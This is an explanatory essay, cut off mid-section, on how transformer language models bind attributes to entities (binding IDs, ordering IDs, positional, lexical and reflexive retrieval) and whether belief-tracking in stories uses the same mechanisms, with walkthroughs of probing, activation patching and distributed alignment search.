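# How transformers bind attributes to entities, and whether tracking agents is the same operation

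## The problem of binding, and why it bears on mindreading

Binding is the task of representing which attribute belongs to which entity in a text. An entity is any person or thing the text mentions, and an attribute is a property, content or state the text gives it. Psychologists study the same problem in human perception, where someone who sees a green square and a blue circle has to keep each colour with its shape. The problem arises for language models whenever a text mentions two things of the same kind. Since about 2021, researchers have looked inside these models to find out how they solve it.

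*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives several models a story about Bob and Carla, who work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. What is in the bottle?

The answer is beer, but a list of the words in the story isn't enough to work that out. If we swap the drinks, so that Bob pours coffee and Carla pours beer, the list stays the same but the right answer changes. A model that answers both versions correctly must have some internal record that ties the beer to the bottle and to Bob.

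The record has to be in the activations, the numbers the model computes afresh for each text, because the weights are set in training and then stay the same for every text. The weights can hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but Bob's beer exists only in this story, and he may have a coffee in the next. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an example that needs both kinds of storage: Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. The model can use its weights to get from Thailand to Bangkok, but it needs the activations to link Bob to Thailand.

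### From drinks to beliefs

Prakash and colleagues asked what Bob *believes* the bottle contains, rather than what it actually contains. Their question is therefore about mindreading, or theory of mind, which means attributing mental states such as beliefs and desires to others or oneself.

Answering what Bob believes is in his own bottle requires little more than binding Bob, bottle and beer together. The cup is harder, because knowing what is in it is not enough. Under the prompt's instructions, a character has beliefs only about actions that the character performs or observes, and the answer is otherwise "unknown". So the right answer about Bob and the cup is "unknown", unless the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, in which case it is "coffee".

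In a false-belief task, what a person believes differs from what is true. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look requires using her outdated belief that the marble is in the basket, rather than the marble's actual location.

A model that follows such stories does entity tracking, which means keeping an entity's attributes correct as the text goes on, including after they change. This becomes agent-tracking when the entity is an agent and the attributes include what it sees, believes or wants. A model might have to store both "the box holds a map" and "Carla believes the cup holds tea", which look much alike except that the second has one more participant. If the same machinery stores both, is there anything left for a dedicated mindreading faculty to do? Such a faculty would be a system whose particular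 function is mindreading, distinct from the systems that track things in general, though philosophers disagree about what would count as one.

Answering this requires examining the model's components individually, because a model could pass the tests with or without such a faculty. Finding shared storage wouldn't quite settle the question, because the model still has to determine whether Carla saw the pouring and whose record a question is about. The mechanism for that might be specialised even if the storage isn't.

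(One trap in the vocabulary: some of these papers write that a *model* "believes" a context, meaning only that its answers fit that context. Feng and Steinhardt attach a footnote to disclaim anything more.)

### What a transformer does with the story

The models in question are transformers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model starts from a stored vector for each one. A vector is just a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and each layer reads the vector at a token and adds something to it:

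new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token the residual stream. It is a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because layers add to it, what an early layer writes stays available to all later ones unless some layer deletes it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a prediction of the next token.

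Attention heads move information between tokens. A head works in two steps, matching and then copying:

- At the later token, the head computes a query vector from the residual stream; at each earlier token it computes a key vector. It takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the results), which comes out large when the two vectors point the same way. It then turns these scores into weights that sum to one, so that the best match gets most of the weight.
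- At each earlier token the head also computes a value vector. It mixes the values according to the weights and adds the result to the residual stream of the later token.

Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends and what it copies are separable. To answer "beer", a head at the end of the prompt could match its query with the key at the token "beer" and copy the drink forward. In these terms, the binding problem is what the query and key must contain for the match to land on "beer" and not on "coffee". Most current language models also pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model processes "beer" before the question, so anything it writes there to mark the beer as Bob's has to be useful for questions it hasn't yet processed.

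A vector with thousands of entries can hold many pieces of information at once. An arrow on a map, for example, has an eastward part and a northward part, and either can change without the other. A subspace is a small set of such directions within the activation vectors, which researchers can read or replace separately from the rest. A single attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. The directions that matter needn't line up with individual entries, because one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Looking at one entry at a time may therefore show nothing about where a model keeps its bindings.

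### Reading information out

Probing is the oldest of the methods. A researcher freezes the language model, records the vector at a word such as "bottle" across thousands of stories, and trains a small classifier to predict the drink from that vector alone. If the classifier succeeds on new stories, the vector contains information about the drink. Researchers usually keep the classifier simple, often linear, because a powerful one might compute an answer that the vector doesn't explicitly represent.

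A successful probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, raises this problem, which early work mostly skipped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a vector can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later component reads, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

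Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used probes to study entity tracking and went some way towards closing that gap. They worked with BART and T5, older transformers whose encoders let early tokens draw on later ones. In one set of texts, people drain, pour and mix coloured liquids in beakers, and the researchers trained a linear probe to recover each beaker's final contents from the model's vectors for the words that first described it. With T5, the probe was right for 75.5% of beakers, a modest gain over the 62.7% achieved by assuming that nothing had changed, and it recovered the whole set of beakers in only 14.3% of cases. Probes that read the words for a *different* beaker did barely better than naming the most common outcome, as binding would predict, but in a second set of texts, from a text-based game, reading from the wrong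 object lowered the score by only one to three points. The researchers also took one text that empties the first beaker and another that empties the second, and transplanted the second beaker's vectors from the latter into the former, creating a mixture that no real text had produced. T5's next instructions fitted a world with both beakers empty 75.4% of the time, against 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unmixed texts. The representations therefore influenced what the model wrote, but how the model finds the right beaker's record remained open.

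### Swapping information in, and taking it away

That transplant is an example of activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, in which researchers replace an internal activation with the one from another input and see how the answer changes. Most of what they know about binding is based on this method. The following test is from Prakash and colleagues.

1. Choose two prompts. In the original, David and Carla work in the restaurant and David fills the bottle with beer, but the question asks what *Bob* believes the bottle contains. There is no Bob in the story, and the model answers "unknown". The counterfactual prompt is identical except that Bob stands in David's place, and the model answers "beer".
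2. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save the residual-stream vectors at Bob's name in the story, at one layer.
3. Run the model on the original prompt. At the same layer, overwrite the vectors at David's name with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and read off the answer. If the vectors at the name carry what the model needs, "unknown" becomes "beer".
5. Repeat for other layers, other tokens and other pairs of prompts.

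At the earliest layers, a change in the answer to "beer" is expected, because the vector is still close to the word itself and patching it amounts to retyping the name. Past a certain layer, the patch no longer has this effect because the relevant information from the name has already reached the later tokens. Prakash and colleagues mapped where this happens for people, containers and drinks. They found that information about the person and the container in the question reaches the final token first, and that the drink replaces it there in later layers.

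*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that a patch can only find activations that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Bob and David both come first in their stories, so this pair can't show whether the model tracks people by name or by order of appearance. Testing that requires pairs in which the order changes.

The result of a patch also depends on its direction. Restoring an answer tests whether a component is sufficient, breaking one tests whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other. If an answer requires both components A and B to be right, patching a good A into a run where everything else is wrong doesn't restore the answer, because B is still wrong, but patching a bad A into a good run breaks it. If A and B are duplicates and either alone is enough, patching in a good A restores the answer, but patching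 in a bad A doesn't break it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of metric and the way the second prompt is constructed can also change the findings.

Ablation, a cruder method than patching, removes a component's contribution by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many texts. The researcher then looks at what the model can no longer do. Zeroing the vector at "bottle" removes information about the word, its grammar and the bottle's contents, whereas a well-chosen patch changes only one of these. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup heads that take over when the usual head is ablated, and cite a study in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect. A small drop in performance after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. If performance on belief questions drops sharply,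 that is also weak evidence for a mindreading faculty, unless the same ablation leaves ordinary entity tracking intact.

### Scoring a hypothesis and finding the subspace

A researcher can patch many activations to piece together a circuit, which is the set of components that carry out a task and the connections between them. A common alternative is to first write down an algorithm the model might be running, then search the activations for its variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this "what-then-where".

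Researchers usually score such a hypothesis by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For each pair of prompts, they swap a variable in the algorithm and the matching activations in the model. IIA is the proportion of pairs for which the algorithm and the model then give the same output. If the algorithm predicts "coffee" after the swap in 80 pairs, and the model's answer changes to "coffee" in 72 of them, IIA is 0.9. IIA needs a baseline for comparison, because guessing scores about 0.5 on a yes-or-no task.

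Swapping the entire vector at a token often moves too much, so one wants to swap only the subspace that holds the variable. Let P be the operation that keeps the part of a vector lying in that subspace and discards everything else. Then the patched vector is

h_new = P·h_counterfactual + (h_original − P·h_original)

which takes the chosen part from one run and the rest from the other. But which subspace? Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search to find it, and illustrate the idea with a network small enough to check by hand.

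The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers, adds them, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. For the input (0, 1) the hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94; for (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. If the first hidden number stood for the first input, moving it from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run should make the network behave as if both inputs were 1. But 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false", which suggests that the first hidden number does not stand for the first input. If we instead undo the rotation before the swap and redo it afterwards, we swap exactly the first input. The result is then 0.08, and the network outputs "true". The network therefore does represent the first input, but in a combination of the two hidden numbers rather than in either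 one alone.

Nobody knows the angle in a real model, so distributed alignment search learns it. It starts with some rotation of the activation vector, swaps the first few rotated dimensions between runs, rotates back, and compares the model's output with what the algorithm predicts. Gradient descent, the method used to train networks, then adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference, while the model's own weights stay frozen. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching "in a transformed basis". The original version needs a manual search for the number of dimensions to swap, but a later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number too.

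The gain can be large. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects match in the same way (both equal or both unequal). Their method found subspaces for the two equality judgements with an IIA of up to 1.00, compared with 0.60 for the best brute-force search over groups of neurons.

A search this flexible might find structure that isn't there, so they also ran it on untrained networks that scored at chance. The search failed on small networks, but interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rose when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input. They take the results as a sign that the method can't build new behaviour out of random structure, but the results are also a reason to check any learned subspace on prompts not used in the search.

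Their other experiment bears more directly on beliefs. In a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a representation of a relation between two words, such as the fact that being a dog entails being a mammal. But they could split it almost completely into one part for each word's identity (IIA of 0.97 to 0.98), so it held the two words and no relation between them. The equality judgements did not split in this way. A subspace that seems to hold what Carla believes might represent her believing something, or it might hold only Carla, the cup and the tea.

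## How a model binds two names to two countries

Feng and Steinhardt turned their example about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand into a test called CAPITALS, in which a model must name the city where one of them lives. The names and countries vary from text to text, but each is a single token. Most of the experiments use LLaMA-30B, a model with about 30 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023.

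The binding ID hypothesis is that the model numbers the pairs as it reads. It gives the first person and the first country one abstract label, called a binding ID, and gives the second person and country a different one. The label doesn't depend on who the people are or which countries they live in. If we count from 0, the second pair gets the label 1, so the vector at "Bob" holds the name and the label 1, and the vector at "Thailand" holds the country and the label 1. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks up his label and fetches the country with the same label.

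The model could do the task in simpler ways. By the time it reaches "Thailand", it has already processed "Bob", so it could store a copy of his name there. Or it could keep no record and pick the first country after the name. Feng and Steinhardt test these alternatives in their first two experiments.

### Transplanted countries and shifted positions

Suppose one text pairs Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, and another pairs Carol with Japan and David with Peru. Feng and Steinhardt run the model on both, then overwrite the vectors at "France", in every layer, with the vectors at "Japan". The model now gives Tokyo a high probability when the question is about Alice, and it still answers Bangkok for Bob. This suggests that the vectors at "Japan" don't rely on a copy of Carol's name, since they would then be useless for a question about Alice.

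Names behave the same way. With both Alice and France replaced, a question about Carol gets Tokyo. A question about Alice, whose name is no longer in the stored vectors, gets roughly equal probabilities for all the candidates. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability: one can exchange the person or the country separately, and the newcomer inherits the old one's partner. (In practice they also had to replace the vectors at the token after each name, because the model stores binding information there too.)

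The other experiment changes the positions assigned to vectors but not the vectors themselves. This is possible because LLaMA uses rotary position embeddings, which apply a token's position only when an attention head compares a query with a key, and never add it to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore have the heads process a vector from token 8 as if it came from token 20. Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names one token at a time until they had swapped places, and then did the same with the two countries.

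Moving the names changed almost nothing, and moving the countries made a country slightly and gradually more probable as it moved later in the text. If position alone determined the pairing, the answers should have switched completely. Feng and Steinhardt treat the drift toward later countries as a bias and still call the model position-independent, because the later country gains probability whichever person the question is about. One can therefore estimate and subtract the drift without knowing the right answers.

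Their accuracy scores include such a correction. They take each candidate country's log probability, subtract its median over all the questions, and pick the country with the highest result. Without this correction, the model's accuracy would probably be somewhat lower than the figures below.

After changing a vector, Feng and Steinhardt freeze the others instead of letting the model recompute them. This isolates the effect of the change, but the experiments can then show only how the model uses the stored vectors when it processes a question, not how it assigned the labels when it computed those vectors.

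### Labels as vectors

How can the vector at "Thailand" hold a country and a label at once? The simplest way would be addition. For an entity e, an attribute a and a label k, the hypothesis is

Γ_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here Γ_E(e,k) is the whole vector at the entity's token, f_E(e) is the part that identifies the entity, and b_E(k) is the binding ID vector. The second line splits the attribute's vector in the same way.

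Nobody can observe b_A(k) by itself, but Feng and Steinhardt estimate the difference between two labels, Δ_A(k) = b_A(k) − b_A(0). They take the vector at country k in one text, subtract the vector at country 0 in another, and average over 500 samples. Because the countries vary at random, their contributions cancel and the difference in labels remains. They estimate Δ_E(k) from the names in the same way.

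A toy model with three dimensions shows how this works. Let the first two numbers in each vector identify the person or country, and let the third hold the label, which is +1 for the first pair and −1 for the second:

- Alice: (2, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 1)
- France: (3, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (3, 1, 1)
- Bob: (0, 2, 0) + (0, 0, −1) = (0, 2, −1)
- Thailand: (1, 3, 0) + (0, 0, −1) = (1, 3, −1)

For a question about Bob, the toy model multiplies Bob's third number by each country's third number and picks the country with the higher score. France gets −1 × 1 = −1 and Thailand gets −1 × −1 = 1, so the model picks Thailand and answers Bangkok.

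Now we estimate Δ_A(1). In this text, the second country's vector minus the first's is (1, 3, −1) − (3, 1, 1) = (−2, 2, −2), which mixes the change of label with the change of country. In a text that mentions Thailand first and France second, the difference is (3, 1, −1) − (1, 3, 1) = (2, −2, −2). Averaging the two differences cancels the change of country and leaves the change of label, (0, 0, −2).

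Adding this Δ to France gives (3, 1, −1), and subtracting it from Thailand gives (1, 3, 1). For the question about Bob, France now scores 1 and Thailand −1, so the toy model outputs Paris. If we also swap the labels on the names, Bob becomes (0, 2, 1), Thailand scores 1 again, and the output changes back to Bangkok.

In a real model, the labels need not correspond to any single entry, and names and countries may use different label vectors. The prediction is still the same, and LLaMA-30B's results match it closely. The table shows accuracy on questions about the first person and the second person, scored against the original text.

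| Labels swapped | With the estimated Δ: first, second person | With random vectors of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99, 1.00 | |
| Countries only | 0.00, 0.03 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| Names only | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97, 0.99 | 0.97, 1.00 |

A model that could not match people to cities would score about 0.5. A score near 0 means that it reliably named the other person's city. The last row suggests that the edits did not damage its record of the pairs, since two edits that each damaged the record would be unlikely to restore it together.

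Random vectors of the same length did not change the answers, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit and not just its size.

The model can also reason from the edited labels. In a harder task, the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, then asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The model has to link Elizabeth to France, France to Paris, and Paris to tan. LLaMA-65B scored 0.73 and 0.79 on the two people without edits, between 0.24 and 0.28 with the labels swapped on one side, and 0.71 and 0.77 with them swapped on both.

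Feng and Steinhardt also tried statements with three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". These are closer to what a belief requires, since a belief links a person, a thing and what the person believes about it. The swaps worked almost perfectly here too. But each test held one of the three terms constant (for example, everyone was from Italy), so the model only had to match two terms. Whether one label can tie three varying terms together remains open.

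### How general the labels are

The labels could be a handful of unrelated codes, or points in a space where the points in between also work as labels. To find out, Feng and Steinhardt used the smaller LLaMA-13B, which needs less computation. They estimated Δ(1) and Δ(2), which together define a plane, from texts with three pairs. Then they took a text with two pairs and subtracted Δ(1) from the second, which gave both pairs the same label and reduced accuracy to chance. They then gave each pair a new label from the plane.

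Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two new labels were close together but was consistently high when they were far apart, even for points well outside the triangle formed by the three original labels. The model therefore seems to use the closest match rather than require an exact one. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that attention heads make this comparison when they match queries with keys.

They also tested whether labels from one task work in another. They erased the labels in CAPITALS texts with three pairs, where chance is 0.33, and added back differences estimated elsewhere:

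| Source of the labels | What the texts pair | Accuracy on CAPITALS |
|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS | People and countries | 0.88 |
| PARALLEL | People and countries, with all the people listed first | 0.87 |
| FRUITS | People and foods | 0.80 |
| SHAPES | Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| BIOS | People and one-sentence biographies | 0.47 |
| Zero vectors | | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | | 0.31 |

PARALLEL uses sentences like "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", so its labels can't simply mark which words share a clause. SHAPES matters more for the question of mindreading, because its texts contain no people. With labels from coloured shapes, the model can still keep three people's homes apart most of the time, which suggests that much of this machinery works the same way whether or not an entity is an agent. The drop from 0.88 to 0.71 means that part of it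 may be specific to the task, but there is no evidence that this part is specific to agents, since living somewhere isn't a mental state.

Across the LLaMA models and Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes, the swaps worked better as model size increased, and every sufficiently large model used binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt take this as a counterexample to the common intuition that larger models are harder to interpret.

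### A task without labels

Feng and Steinhardt found that models also use a method other than binding IDs, in a multiple-choice task where the model classifies a film review. The prompt lists the options before the review, for example C for "Negative" and A for "Positive", and the model must answer with the right letter. They used tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, because LLaMA-30B couldn't do the task.

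Feng and Steinhardt compared this prompt with one where the letters are swapped, so that A stands for "Negative" and C for "Positive". "Negative" comes first in both. If the model used binding IDs, the vectors at "Negative" would hold the same word and the same binding ID in both prompts, and copying them across would change nothing. But copying only the vectors at the end of each option, at "ative" and the space after it, switched the model's answers almost completely. Those vectors must therefore contain the option's letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

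The transplants ruled out this same strategy for CAPITALS, where it would have meant that a country's vector held a copy of the person's name. Why this model uses it is unclear, because both the task and the model differ from those in the CAPITALS experiment.

### Labels that follow the order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that a pair's label depends on the order in which the text mentions things. They use lists that place seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Box Z contains the". They use the term "ordering ID" for the model's internal code for an entity's position among the entities, or an attribute's position among the attributes.

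For 1,000 texts, the researchers recorded the vector at the box's name in the final query. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, especially layer 8, the vectors were arranged along the first of these directions by the order in which the boxes were mentioned, whatever the boxes' names. The researchers found similar patterns in Llama 3, Qwen1.5, Pythia and the fine-tuned model Float-7B.

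To check that the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues moved the vector along it in steps. In one text the boxes held coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order, and the query was about the first box. After one to six steps, the model answered stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, respectively. It gave "map" twice and skipped "coat". The researchers explain this by saying that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can stay within one range or jump over the next. They chose the step size, which explains why one step moves the answer by about one place, but not why further steps follow the order of the list.

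A second version of the edit resembles Feng and Steinhardt's averaging. Let B be the operation that reads off a vector's coordinates in the ordering subspace, and Bᵀ the one that turns such coordinates back into a full-sized vector. Let x_k be the vector for a box with ordering ID k. Then

s = average of (B·x_k − B·x_0)

x_new = x + α·Bᵀ·s

where α sets the strength of the push. This too moved the answers towards the object at place k.

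Feng and Steinhardt intervene on the labels of the stored names and countries, whereas Dai and colleagues change the label that the query looks for. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open how the model writes the order into the original list and how the query retrieves it.

In an ordinary list, later boxes also sit at later token positions, so the direction might encode position instead of order. Dai and colleagues ran three controls:

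- They repeated dummy statements such as "the PC is in Box Z" to give boxes with different places in the order the same token position. The boxes still lined up by order.
- They put filler of varying length in front of the list, such as "I will find out that". Values along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler.
- They inserted a run of "ah, ah" after the first pair, so that an interjection stood where the second box used to be. The steps moved the answers through the list much as before.

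### Are binding IDs just ordering IDs?

Ordering IDs are compatible with position independence, because order of mention is different from token position. Adding filler words between two names changes how far apart they are, but not which comes first. In Feng and Steinhardt's position experiment, the model had already written the labels, and the researchers froze them before changing the positions. The experiment therefore shows that the model doesn't need the position to *read* a label, but the model could still have used order to *assign* it.

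Feng and Steinhardt's tasks can't distinguish binding by a shared label from binding by a shared place in the order. All their main templates, including PARALLEL, pair the first entity with the first attribute and the second with the second, so both explanations predict the same answers.

In one set of texts that Dai and colleagues looked at, nothing relates the objects to the boxes: the apple is somewhere, Box E is somewhere else, and the bell and Box F "are scattered around". Each object's order along the direction was still strongly correlated with that of the box mentioned with it, only slightly less than in the normal texts. Since the model assigns ordering IDs even to unrelated things, something else has to represent a relation such as being *in* a box.

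Another set puts seven objects in fewer boxes, for example three objects in the first box and two in each of the others. If the model counted objects and boxes separately, the third object would lie closest to the third box, even though it is in the first. Dai and colleagues found that objects tended to lie closer to their own boxes than to others, which suggests that the code isn't purely a count of each kind. This is weaker evidence than the steering because it comes from measuring distances rather than from an intervention.

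*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation, arguing that models track the order of facts rather than the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear," Carol is the third person named but the subject of the second fact. Zhou compared the vector at the end of a question about someone like Carol with the typical vector for each position. It was closer to the vector for the fact's position than to the one for the name's position in 99.2% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, and in 96.2% for both Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

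Interventions support the same conclusion. Zhou changes a question from what Alice eats to what Bob eats, records how the vector changes, averages that change over many texts, and adds the average to the vector for a question about a new text. In the texts with two subjects, a vector chosen by the order of facts produced the predicted answer in 65.3% of cases for Qwen, 34.0% for Gemma and 12.1% for Llama. A vector chosen by the order of names never did in any of the three models, which is strong evidence against that alternative, although the Llama figure for the order of facts is low.

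So a binding ID seems to originate as a rather abstract ordering ID. The model sets it by counting statements, regardless of their subject, and then uses it as an address that it can match by closeness. Feng and Steinhardt's plane of artificial labels shows that the address can even take values that correspond to no position in a list. Prakash and colleagues later also found ordering IDs for the characters in their stories.

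### The same structure in newer models

Order-based retrieval also appears in models newer than LLaMA, Pythia and Llama 2. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found it in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Zhou's results extend this to Gemma 3. In ordinary lists of four facts, the averaged vector selected the predicted fact in 84.1% of cases for Qwen, 53.9% for Gemma and 36.2% for Llama, while random vectors almost never did.

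Zhou also reproduces two of the older findings. When filler made order and token distance predict different facts, the models followed order more often, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama. A vector estimated from sentences about eating also transferred to sentences about owning animals or visiting cities, much as binding IDs transferred between tasks. Once rescaled, it worked nearly as well as vectors estimated from those sentences. These experiments confirm that newer models look facts up by order, but they don't directly test the labels on the names and foods, because Zhou edits only the last token of the prompt.

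Feng and Steinhardt guessed that the comparison between labels happens inside attention heads, and other work has begun to look for it there. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolates features for order of mention in the heads' queries and keys. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) averages queries and keys over 100 prompts to estimate a direction for each binding ID, then shifts the queries and keys from one ID to another. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) extends the ordering subspace to a grid, with one index for the entity and another for the relation.

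The closest test of the original mechanism comes from much smaller networks. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on sequences of two arbitrary pairs followed by a query. Swapping the average label vectors flipped the answer every time. The swap had the same effect in plain multilayer networks without attention, so binding IDs may be a natural solution to the problem rather than something specific to transformers. They seem to require varied training data, since the flip rate fell to 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens.

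Nearly all the early evidence comes from short lists, and Feng and Steinhardt used at most three pairs in their main tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that in lists of twenty, a model can no longer reliably identify the middle pairs by order alone.

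## How a model finds the right pair among many

A text with two pairs is an easy test of binding, because even a very imprecise internal code for order can distinguish the first pair from the last. Two pairs also make a patch hard to interpret. If the patch changes the answer, the new answer is usually the other pair's attribute, so quite different retrieval methods would produce the same result.

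Early results hinted at problems with longer lists. When Dai and colleagues stepped through seven boxes, the model skipped the coat, the object exactly in the middle. The restaurant belief stories have only two characters, so a method that works for Bob and Carla might fail in a story with twenty people.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to twenty groups. A group is the set of things that one clause links, such as Ann and ale in "Ann loves ale".

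### Three ways to look up an answer

Suppose a model reads a list of four groups: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. It must then answer what Tim loves. Three small algorithms reach "tea". Each stores one item at the end of the question, then uses it to search the list.

- **Positional:** store the index of the group that the question is about, which is 4, and return the food or drink in group 4. This is retrieval by ordering ID.
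- **Lexical:** store the queried entity, Tim, and return the food or drink in Tim's group.
- **Reflexive:** store a pointer to the answer itself, tea, and return whatever the pointer picks out, provided that it is in the text.

The question "Who loves tea?" shows how the reflexive mechanism works. The model processes "Tim" before "tea", so the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, and searching for tea finds no match there. But when the model reaches "tea" in the list, it can copy a pointer to Tim into the vector at that token. When the question mentions tea, the model finds the earlier "tea" and follows its pointer back to "Tim". Although this sounds circular, the model doesn't need to know the answer in order to find it.

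### A patch that separates them

In ordinary text the three algorithms always agree, so a model's normal answers can't show which one it uses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues start with the text "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They then write a second text in which the three stored items belong to three different groups of the original.

They run the model on this text, save the residual-stream vector at the last token, and copy it into the run on the original text. Each mechanism now predicts a different answer to the original question about Tim:

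| Mechanism | Stored item in the original | Item that the patch brings in | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 4 | 2 | jam |
| Lexical | Tim | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pointer to tea | pointer to pie | pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | | | tea |

Four different answers require at least four groups, so nobody could have run this test on two pairs.

The patch also has to be made at a layer where the last token already holds the stored items but doesn't yet hold the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, the items build up over layers 16 to 18. For each model, the researchers patch the last layer before retrieval starts.

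"Pie" is also the correct answer to the second text, so the patch might carry a finished answer instead of a pointer. To check, the researchers changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which appears nowhere in the original. A patch at the usual layer did not produce "cod", but a patch one layer later did. So at the usual layer the vector holds a pointer, which cannot retrieve "cod" from a text that doesn't contain it.

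Blocking attention between particular tokens gave further evidence that the model has to fetch the reflexive pointer from the list, an extra step it doesn't need for the lexical signal, which it can form from the question alone. For questions whose answer comes first in its group, accuracy fell to 6% when the queried word could attend to neither its earlier mention nor the token after it. For questions whose answer comes last, accuracy was still 90% when the queried word could not attend to any of the entities in the list.

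The lexical mechanism requires the vector at "tea" to hold some trace of Tim. Feng and Steinhardt's transplants may have been unable to detect such traces, though the results seemed to rule them out. When they replaced the vectors for "France" with those for "Japan", any trace of Carol in the new vectors would have matched nothing in a question about Alice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that when a lexical or reflexive signal has nothing to match, Gemma 2 2B relies on order instead, and order alone would have led to the answer "Tokyo".

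### Lists of twenty

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested all nine models on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on eight more tasks. In most tasks a group has three members, such as a musician, a genre and an instrument, and any of the three can be the answer.

In the first and last groups, the answer depends almost entirely on position. In the middle of the list, the positional mechanism accounts for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the other answers match none of the three predictions but are close to the group that the positional mechanism predicts, so position still gives an approximate location.

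The other two mechanisms make up for this blur. The model relies mostly on the reflexive pointer when the answer is the first member of its group, mostly on the lexical signal when it is the last, and on both when it is in between. This pattern is expected of a model that reads from left to right.

The results depend mainly on how many groups a list contains, rather than on its length. When the researchers padded shorter lists with filler until they were as long as a list of twenty, the results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists.

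The boxes task is the only one of the ten without people in it, and it shows the same pattern as the rest. Like the labels from coloured shapes, this result gives no sign that the model needs a special mechanism to look up facts about people. However, none of these tasks includes questions about what anyone believes.

Zhou offers a geometric explanation for why order is blurry in the middle. In lists of up to eight facts, the typical vectors for neighbouring places get closer together as the list goes on, so a small error is enough to shift a question from one place to the next. Zhou's averaged vectors reached a fact more reliably when its place was farther from its nearest neighbour, and this distance explained 82% of the variation within models. Success was highest for the first fact (82–95% in Qwen2.5-7B), fell towards the middle, and in most lists rose slightly at the end.

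### Adding the signals together

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive items point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on where i_P is in the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref can differ from group to group.

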